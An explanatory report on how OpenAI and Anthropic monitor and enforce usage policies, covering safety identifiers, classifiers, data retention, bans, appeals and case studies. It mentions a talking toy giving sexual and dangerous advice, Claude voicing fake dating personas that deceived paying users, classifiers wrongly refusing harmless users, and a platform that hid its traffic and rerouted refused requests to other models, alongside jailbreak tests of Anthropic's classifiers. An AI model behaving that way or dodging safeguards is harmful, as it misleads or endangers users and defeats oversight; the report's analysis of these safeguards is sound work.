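OpenAI doesn't specify the risk levels or how many requests count as "repeatedly". It warns that its criteria may change with new models or new kinds of use.

OpenAI can act against a single end user too. The mildest measure is to delay a streamed answer while OpenAI runs more checks. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

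Some delays affect a whole account. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. More such requests can extend the period, so it has no fixed length. In Codex, a user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check.

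When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that person's safety identifier, the code the developer sends with each request. Later requests to GPT-5 with the same identifier return an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

These checks cover a small part of the usage policy. OpenAI names only biology and chemistry as grounds for blocking an identifier, and cybersecurity has its own rules. OpenAI doesn't mention sexual content there, but its help page on deactivated accounts lists "nudity and sexual content" among common violations. A developer whose users write love scenes therefore can't assume that a warning, a seven-day wait and a block on one user will come before a ban.

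### How safety identifiers work

Each user's identifier has to be unique and stay the same every time they use the application. OpenAI recommends making one by hashing the user's name or email address. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the address.

However, someone who already has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret key before hashing, so that outsiders can't reproduce the result. The key has to stay the same, because changing it would give every user a new identifier and break the link to their past behaviour.

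Visitors who haven't logged in have no name or address to hash. OpenAI lets developers send a session ID for them instead, but this gives much weaker protection, because a blocked visitor can often get a new session by clearing the browser's cookies.

The developer also has to send the identifier in every part of the API it uses. An application that sends identifiers with text requests but not with image requests is still exposed when someone misuses its image tool. Gateways can also pass identifiers along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how Vercel customers can send one for each end user, so that a provider can act against that person without affecting the customer's other traffic.

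OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. Leaving them out saves a developer a few lines of code but creates a large risk, because OpenAI then sees all the application's users as one customer.

### One abuser among 50,000 users

Suppose the Spanish-practice site has grown to 50,000 users, who each send ten messages a day. One of them starts using the role-play to ask how to make a toxin, and sends 20 such messages a day. Suppose also that OpenAI's classifier catches all of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers refused harmless queries.

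The site sends about 500,000 messages a day, so the classifier wrongly flags about 250 of them. The abuser raises the total to 270. If the errors are random, the number of false flags will vary by about 16 from day to day (the square root of 250), so 20 more would hardly stand out in the daily total. OpenAI could still notice the abuse by reading the flagged messages.

The flag count is much more useful with user identifiers. An ordinary user gets a false flag about once every 200 days, while the abuser gets 20 in one day. A biology student practising Spanish for a conference might also get several flags a week, but OpenAI would still have only a few people to review instead of 50,000.

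| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the warning? | The site, with no code linking it to a user | The site, which can link it to one user |
| Who has to find the abuser? | The site, usually within seven days | OpenAI |
| Who loses access if the requests continue? | All 50,000 users | The abuser |
| What can still go wrong? | The site searches its logs and finds the wrong person | The abuser opens a new account |

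Without identifiers, the site's best chance of finding the user responsible is to run past messages through the free moderation endpoint and count the flags for each user. That works only if it has kept the messages. If it can't find the user, the other 49,999 users lose their conversation partner, although the site could switch to another model.

Identifiers let the site send OpenAI's notices about a user to its support staff, who can look up the account and close it. But if signing up takes only an email address, the abuser can return within minutes under a new identifier. OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, for instance by requiring a payment card. Identifiers reduce the site's risk, but OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation for repeated violations.

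A mistaken block is harder to deal with. If OpenAI wrongly blocked one user in 10,000, five of the site's users would lose access with no way to get their identifiers unblocked. The site creates the identifiers and could give these people new ones, but to OpenAI this would look like helping banned users return. A sensible developer would contact OpenAI first and keep a record of the exchange. OpenAI ought to offer a procedure for handling mistaken blocks, since it admits its classifiers make mistakes.

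### Separate rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, get extra automated checks in the API. The sanctions in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* resemble those for biology but are easier to reverse.

If an organisation's suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke its access to these models, and its requests return the error code `cyber_policy`. If the organisation sends user identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access only for the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends, so the suspension seems to last seven days. Under the biology rules, customers usually have seven days before losing access.

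OpenAI still reviews applications in advance where the work is most dangerous. A security company may have good reasons to send many alarming requests. It can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but approval covers only a particular person or service, project and model. Life sciences researchers have a separate special access programme.

### What OpenAI stores and who can read it

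To find patterns of abuse, OpenAI needs some record of what customers have sent. By default it keeps prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. (The moderation endpoint is an exception, with no abuse-monitoring logs.) Customers who handle medical records or trade secrets can apply for more privacy. OpenAI's *Your data* describes several arrangements:

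| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps for abuse monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, answers and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | Possible |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No prompts or answers | Only images flagged as possible CSAM |
| Zero data retention | The same, with further limits on storage for product features | Only images flagged as possible CSAM |
| Private Retention | Prompts and answers in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it, or for images flagged as possible CSAM |
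| Safety Retention | Prompts and answers that a classifier flags | Yes |

CSAM is child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags for it, even from customers with zero data retention.

Once OpenAI has approved them, customers can choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention. OpenAI can impose the last two on a particular customer, for particular models, after written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it needs the text to investigate or prevent a severe risk. A hospital that has promised its patients zero data retention therefore needs a plan in case it receives such a notice.

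Zero data retention makes slow or scattered abuse hard to detect. The older checks compatible with it look at one interaction at a time, so they can miss someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. This may be why OpenAI applies additional request-by-request cybersecurity checks to customers with zero data retention, who can get a `cyber_policy` error in the middle of a streamed answer.

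In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own storage and OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns across them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the text.

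Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's system is better for privacy, but it makes errors harder to correct. If the system wrongly flags a vaccine company's research as weapons work, nobody at OpenAI can read the prompts and notice the mistake. The vaccine company has to investigate and decide whether to reveal confidential research to clear its name. A customer who really is misusing the API has no reason to share anything.

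### Appeals

OpenAI promises in its usage policies that if it has made a mistake, "we will work to make things right". A customer can appeal through a link in the notification email or a form on OpenAI's website, giving the account details and any explanation of how they used the service. The help page gives no figures on how many accounts OpenAI closes, how many people appeal or how many get their accounts back. It also gives no deadline for a reply.

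OpenAI has suspended accounts by mistake. On 5 June 2026 it was restoring them, and it declared the problem resolved the next morning, according to a copy of its status notices in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026).

One person who received a ban email that day kept trying to regain access. Support staff confirmed that a fault had closed some accounts and suggested a second appeal, but the user couldn't find a way to submit one (rvarella, *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI forum). Staff then said the responsible team had reviewed the case and upheld the ban, and that they couldn't explain it further. They directed the user to a privacy portal for a copy of their data. The ban may have been correct, but OpenAI had just admitted closing accounts by mistake, so a refusal to explain was a poor response to someone asking what they had done wrong.

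Developers report similar experiences with API accounts. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reports losing access in March 2026 without warning or mention of a specific violation, then having an appeal refused in less than a day. The developer in *Account Deactivated in Error* runs public applications from the UK and suspects that the deactivation was caused by users in countries OpenAI doesn't serve. Both reports are unverified and come from people who want their access back. If the reports are accurate, though, the careful sequence for biology requests isn't typical of how OpenAI enforces its other rules.

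### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, after outside testers found that its talking teddy bear would discuss sex with them. The bear, Kumma, normally ran on GPT-4o. FoloToy, a paying developer, had clearly violated OpenAI's rule against exposing minors to sexual content.

Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, bought AI toys and talked to them, sometimes for up to an hour. When they brought up "kink", the teddy bear Kumma explained it in detail and asked about the user's own preferences, as AFP reported in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. It then described bondage and teacher-student role-play. Kumma also gave advice on finding knives and pills and on lighting matches, but in those tests it ran on a Mistral model, according to Landymore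 in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that researchers were surprised at how readily the toy kept introducing new explicit ideas, though they accepted that a child probably wouldn't ask a teddy bear about kink.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November, and by the next day OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI acted quickly, but in response to a public report. Its documented sequence of warnings and blocks wouldn't have detected the problem with FoloToy's bear, Kumma, because those checks began with GPT-5 and cover biology and chemistry. OpenAI has told PIRG that it also runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors, but it hasn't said whether these flagged any of Kumma's conversations. A classifier would need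 data showing that the words came from a toy, since the same words might be acceptable in an application for adults.

FoloToy took all its AI toys off the market for what it called a company-wide safety audit. It resumed sales after about a week, saying it had strengthened its moderation and child-safety rules. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer talked about kinks or explained how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from FoloToy's new rules rather than a change of model.

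It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever let the company back. In late November, FoloToy's website offered customers two versions of GPT-5.1, which had come out that month. Landymore took this to mean the suspension was over, but neither company confirmed it. FoloToy also stated on its site that Kumma now used Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that when PIRG asked OpenAI again in 2026, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at the time.

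Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have been advertising a model it didn't have, or might have opened a new account under another name. It could also have bought access from a gateway, as OpenAI didn't yet require gateways to get its approval. None of these explanations is proven, and customers had no way to check which model the bear used.

PIRG then tested how easily another toymaker could do the same thing. It signed up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, and only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, PIRG built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each time in less than 15 minutes.

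OpenAI says developers are responsible for keeping minors safe in their own products. It now publishes guidance for applications that serve people under 18, and it clarified its rules on children and teenagers in the policy that took effect in November 2026. The guidance and clearer rules help conscientious toymakers, but asking developers at sign-up whether their product is for children would probably do more about careless ones, because OpenAI would then know which developers to watch. The old application review would have asked a similar question.

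### What an investigation adds

OpenAI also has investigators who look for organised misuse. In August 2026 it reported that they had uncovered an influence campaign run by ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia. OpenAI doesn't offer its services there, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location. They used ChatGPT accounts rather than the API, but the case shows that a lot of the evidence of misuse can come from outside the prompts.

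The operators asked ChatGPT in Russian for social media comments, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that a Russian had written them. A classifier that saw one of these requests would have had little evidence of misuse, because many honest people want their English to sound native.

The investigators found the finished comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 site articles the investigators checked were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

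OpenAI's models hadn't written any of the articles on the fake institute's site, so even a perfect classifier run on every prompt would have missed the institute, the most elaborate part of the campaign. The investigators found it by following the links in the posts.

The accounts also led OpenAI to Telegram. One operator had used ChatGPT to write German posts for a channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another had made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye, and kept asking for summaries of them in Russian. Requesting a logo breaks no rule by itself, and counts as evidence of misuse only when the same person is promoting a fake institute.

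Most of the campaign's posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators in Russia were connected to some people in Israel who appeared to have represented the institute at conferences.

Investigations like this require skilled people and a record of what each account has done. OpenAI would have had much more trouble connecting the logos with the posts if the operators had worked through an application that sent no safety identifiers or a customer with zero data retention.

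OpenAI banned the accounts, but it has no power over the website or the Telegram channels, and the operators can move to another company's model. Some also return to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier operation, also probably Russian, that came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that generate video.

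## How Anthropic monitors use of Claude

Anthropic controls misuse of its Claude models with classifiers, account bans and a team of investigators, which are much the same tools OpenAI uses. It also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. Its rule on sexual content is simpler than most other providers' because it bans all explicit material.

### What the policy forbids

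Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to depict or request sex acts, write about sexual fetishes or fantasies, depict incest or bestiality, or hold erotic chats. The rule makes no exception for fiction or adults-only products. Read literally, it covers the love scenes in many mainstream novels. Other sections ban sexualising minors, even in fiction, and making intimate images of people without their consent.

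These rules apply to everyone who uses Claude, including users of Anthropic's own apps, developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and end users of products built on it. A publisher using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock could therefore break Anthropic's rules by editing an explicit scene, even with Bedrock's sexual-content filter turned off. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, but not with publishers.

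The current version of Anthropic's Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). A new section brings together the rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had caught state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run such accounts and sites. A new rule also forbids sustained, needless cruelty to the models. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

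Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new policy with the previous one and found that Anthropic had dropped a ban on using personal data to target individual voters and had taken automatically generated news off its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic may now penalize a customer "if we suspect that you may have violated" the policy, whereas the old wording was "if we learn that you have violated" it. The possible penalties now include a warning and a limit on use, as well as suspension and termination.

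Any company that relies on classifiers often acts on suspicion, so the new wording may only describe what Anthropic already did. Still, it gives customers weaker grounds for contesting a ban, because Anthropic no longer makes its powers conditional on having established a violation. The new policy does help legitimate researchers by stating that a blocked response doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Security and life-sciences researchers can apply for looser safeguards through two verification programmes.

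### From a flagged message to an appeal

Suppose the Spanish-practice site runs on Claude, and a user asks for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords. Classifiers check the prompt and then the answer. Many are Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned to detect one kind of violation, and several can run at once.

If a classifier flags a message, Anthropic can block the response or steer Claude towards a harmless one. The user may see only a refusal.

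Anthropic's Safeguards team then looks at the account as a whole. One phishing request might come from a teacher preparing a lesson on fraud, but fifty requests that each name a different bank are harder to explain. The team also receives reports from users, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The team can warn the customer, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. The policy sets no order or deadline for these steps, whereas OpenAI usually gives an organisation seven days after a warning about biology requests.

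Anthropic lists three common reasons for a ban: repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account in a country it doesn't serve, and breaching its terms of service. To appeal, users log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team looks into the case. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. People with a banned consumer account can still download their data.

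### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's most thoroughly tested filters are its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the first version in a January 2025 paper. The team starts with a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude writes large numbers of prompts and answers of both kinds, and the team trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another reads the answer as Claude produces it and can stop it partway through. If Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

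The team tested this version with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get forbidden answers. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were on. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to bypass the classifiers. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

In the two-stage version that Anthropic described in January 2026, the first check needs little extra compute because it uses the model's internal activations, which are numbers Claude already computes while answering. The stronger second-stage classifier examines the prompt and answer together. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking this version and found one serious weakness.

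If a model costs $1 million a month to run, the first version would add $237,000 and the second about $10,000. The fall in wrongly refused queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is harder to interpret because Anthropic measured the two rates on different models and traffic. The 2025 figure was also too small to distinguish from chance in the team's sample.

Neither rate applies to Anthropic's newest models. Claude Fable 5 has stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology research with both peaceful and military uses, so it will probably refuse virologists more often than these rates suggest.

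### A blocked grant application

In May 2026 a biological-safety classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

The classifier blocked every exchange related to the request, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's staff reviewed the case anyway. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, which worried the reviewers enough to start a full investigation.

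Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of the requests. Its developers knew their customers disliked being blocked and had arranged for other companies' models to answer requests Claude refused.

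Anthropic banned all the associated accounts that month. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. Anthropic is still banning accounts it links to the group.

The classifier worked as intended here, but the ban achieved much less. In two other cases in the same publication, the classifier barely intervened when researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that might lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge an expert's intentions, and that verifying who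 the users are is the safest way to offer help with advanced biology.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A classifier could not detect from one flirtatious message that the recipient thought a person had written it, or that they were paying to reply.

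Staff could find more of these patterns by reading large numbers of conversations, but few users would accept that. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described an alternative called Clio in a December 2024 paper. It works in five steps:

1. Claude notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
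3. Claude writes a title and short description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

An analyst using Clio might see that several thousand conversations asked for search-engine marketing text, without seeing any of the conversations. Clio once helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the repetition across accounts revealed the network.

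Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic found that its classifiers had flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, probably because CVs contain a lot of personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics. A developer reviewing flags one at a time might take a long time to notice these patterns.

Clio is poorly suited to finding a lone attacker because its privacy step discards small groups. Claude can also misdescribe a conversation or leave in a private detail. In a test on about 19,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time. That accuracy is enough to study broad trends but not to ban anyone, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's results. To act against a suspicious group, investigators have to trace it back to individual accounts,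 which removes the anonymity Clio gave those users.

Very rare abuse is also hard to measure this way. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyse 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. Even if the second figure was based on all 250,000 conversations, it would represent only five of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%.

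### What Anthropic stores

Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. It keeps chats in its consumer apps until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. But if an automated system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Both limits apply to individuals, according to *How long do you store my data?*, and to businesses, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

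A flag triggers the longer retention periods even if no person has found that the user broke a rule, so false positives affect privacy as well as access. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a business that sent a million harmless requests would have 500 of them in storage for up to two years.

Businesses can apply for zero data retention, which covers parts of the API and Claude Code. Anthropic then doesn't store their prompts and answers, except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still runs its classifiers and keeps the results. Some features, such as code execution, aren't covered, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

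On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data storage for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers with zero data retention. In September, it announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026), under which the monitoring data would be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

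Before the official announcement, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy of the data doesn't eliminate it. For example, a law firm that holds a month of prompts can still lose them to a hacker or have to hand them over in a lawsuit.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) states that some attacks, such as espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. It adds that Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when a classifier flags possible harm, and they cannot alter the log that records each access. Anthropic also argues that without monitoring it would struggle to notice criminals using a customer's stolen credentials.

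The chikungunya case supports the general argument, since the platform used zero data retention to hide what its users were doing. But it is weaker support for the storage requirement Anthropic adopted. Almost all the cases in Anthropic's September publication, including this one, involved the older or less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The requirement doesn't cover those models, so it wouldn't have exposed the platform.

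### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Editions from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 cover the previous three half-years. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, reproduces the appeals figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
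|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

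It is also hard to tell from them how many bans are wrong. Only about 3.5% of the latest bans led to an appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake and nobody else had a good case, about 0.4% of bans were wrong. If the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the share would be 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The lower figure is probably closer, because many banned accounts belong to people who have no reason to appeal. For example, Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using them to copy Claude's abilities. But some innocent users must give up without appealing, and the reviewers may reject appeals they should accept.

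The totals combine bans made for different reasons. A breakdown by reason would help a great deal, because a mistaken ban for living in an unsupported country raises different problems from a mistaken ban for hacking. Hacking probably accounts for very few of the bans. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, though it may have banned others for the same reason.

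The website No AI Lockout wants every appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". It argues that users who attract public attention can get a platform to reconsider, while everyone else can only submit a form. The site doesn't show how often this happens, but its complaint points to a conflict of interest, because Anthropic writes the rules, runs the classifiers, decides on bans, hears appeals and chooses which statistics to publish. Some of the rules also protect its business. Its policy forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, which is broader than OpenAI's ban on training substitutes for its own products.

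Anthropic says it releases enforcement data "to enable meaningful public dialogue about AI platform safety", and it files more detailed reports on some features of Claude.ai under the EU's Digital Services Act. It also describes its investigations at length, although outsiders can't check them all. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries because, it said, the scientists might not have intended any harm and could suffer if identified. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to trust Anthropic's account of why it banned the scientists.

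An outside auditor could measure the rate of mistaken bans directly by reviewing a random sample. If 20 out of 1,000 were mistakes, the true rate would probably lie between 1.3% and 3.1%, or roughly 150,000 to 350,000 wrongly banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The auditor would need to read some of the users' conversations, so Anthropic would have to ask for their consent or remove identifying details first.

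## Erotica on OpenAI's models: AI Dungeon and the postponed adult mode

Anthropic bans erotica outright, but OpenAI has changed its policy several times. In 2021 it made one of its best-known customers filter sexual stories. It later loosened its written rules and promised erotica to adults, then put that plan on hold.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019 on an OpenAI model that anyone could download, and 100,000 people played it that month. In July 2020 Latitude moved the game to a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI hosted.

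OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Many players used this exemption to write erotica. One player analysed 188,000 adventures created over four days in April 2021 and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. Other players got sex scenes they hadn't asked for, sometimes after trying to mount a dragon. From the game's early months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

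Latitude's first filters matched single words. An optional safe mode removed suggestions that contained certain terms, but some players found that it improved the erotica, because the model switched to euphemisms. Another filter replaced "rape" with "respect" until Latitude dropped it.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI says that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude describes the start differently in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it noticed such scenes in stories players had published and raised the matter itself, and that OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid them.

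Latitude also says OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which didn't allow sex or the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter. It began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

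The filter was meant to stop only sexual content involving minors, and Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult content. But the filter relied on a blocklist, and players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, presumably because it matched the age regardless of the noun that followed. A filter that also required a sexual word could still have made this mistake in the nearly one-third of stories that contained one.

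Latitude also banned some players automatically and later admitted that some of these bans were wrong. Because OpenAI required manual moderation, Latitude's staff read players' stories too. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported the reaction at the time. Many players had written these stories for themselves and never published them. One of them, who goes by Mimi and claims to have written over a million words with the game, told Wired that it "allowed me to explore aspects of my psyche that I never realized existed". In the same week, the player who had analysed the 188,000 adventures revealed that they had downloaded them through a security flaw, since fixed, that had left every story in the game open to the public.

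Some players were banned for text the game had generated. Players discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data, so the game could produce forbidden scenes by itself.

A developer today could partly avoid this by using OpenAI's separate scores for prompts and answers. But in a continuing story, the model's last answer becomes part of the next prompt, so the developer would still have to record who wrote each line before punishing anyone.

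### Where the developer and the players went

In May 2021 OpenAI said Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. By August the two companies had agreed on a compromise, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would continue the story instead of GPT-3. Players got slower responses, but they could keep playing and were wrongly flagged less often.

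The compromise kept unwanted sexual content off OpenAI's model but still let people write it. Providers don't always accept this kind of arrangement. The platform behind the chikungunya application also rerouted refused requests, and Anthropic banned it.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021 and later changed its main AI provider. AI Dungeon's guidebook now promises that nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories and that nothing in them can lead to a ban. Latitude instead filters what the model writes, to prevent content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several responses to each input and shows the player one that passes the filter.

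This makes false positives much less annoying, because a mistake usually doesn't affect the player. If the filter wrongly blocked 10% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, it would block all of a turn's three harmless responses only once in 1,000 turns. The real figure would be higher, because responses to the same input resemble each other.

Some players left for NovelAI, a storytelling service that opened in June 2021. It ran open-weight models itself, so OpenAI had no control over what NovelAI's customers wrote.

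Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, also fell out with OpenAI that year over Project December, which let people chat with GPT-3 personalities, including ones they had designed themselves. Mitchell (2021) argued in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* that the way Project December framed these chats could create an emotional connection with the AI. OpenAI wanted Rohrer to monitor the conversations. Rohrer considered them private and refused, so OpenAI cut off access to GPT-3.

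### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's usage policy, its Model Spec and its definition of the moderation endpoint's "sexual" category all deal with sexual content, and people often confuse them. The category covers content meant to arouse.

| | Usage policy | Model Spec | Endpoint's "sexual" category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Customers and users | OpenAI's models | Text and images that a developer submits |
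| Erotica about consenting adults | Not on the list of prohibited uses | Not by default, with exceptions such as artistic contexts | Gets a high score |
| Consequence | OpenAI can act against an account if a rule is broken | The model declines or writes something milder | None, unless the developer acts on the score |

The OpenAI usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises people under 18. It also forbids exposing minors to sexual content and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". Consensual sexual content for adults isn't among the prohibitions, but that doesn't amount to permission, because OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access to protect its service and lists sexual content as a common violation. The policy also doesn't specify whether "sexual violence" includes a rape scene in a serious novel.

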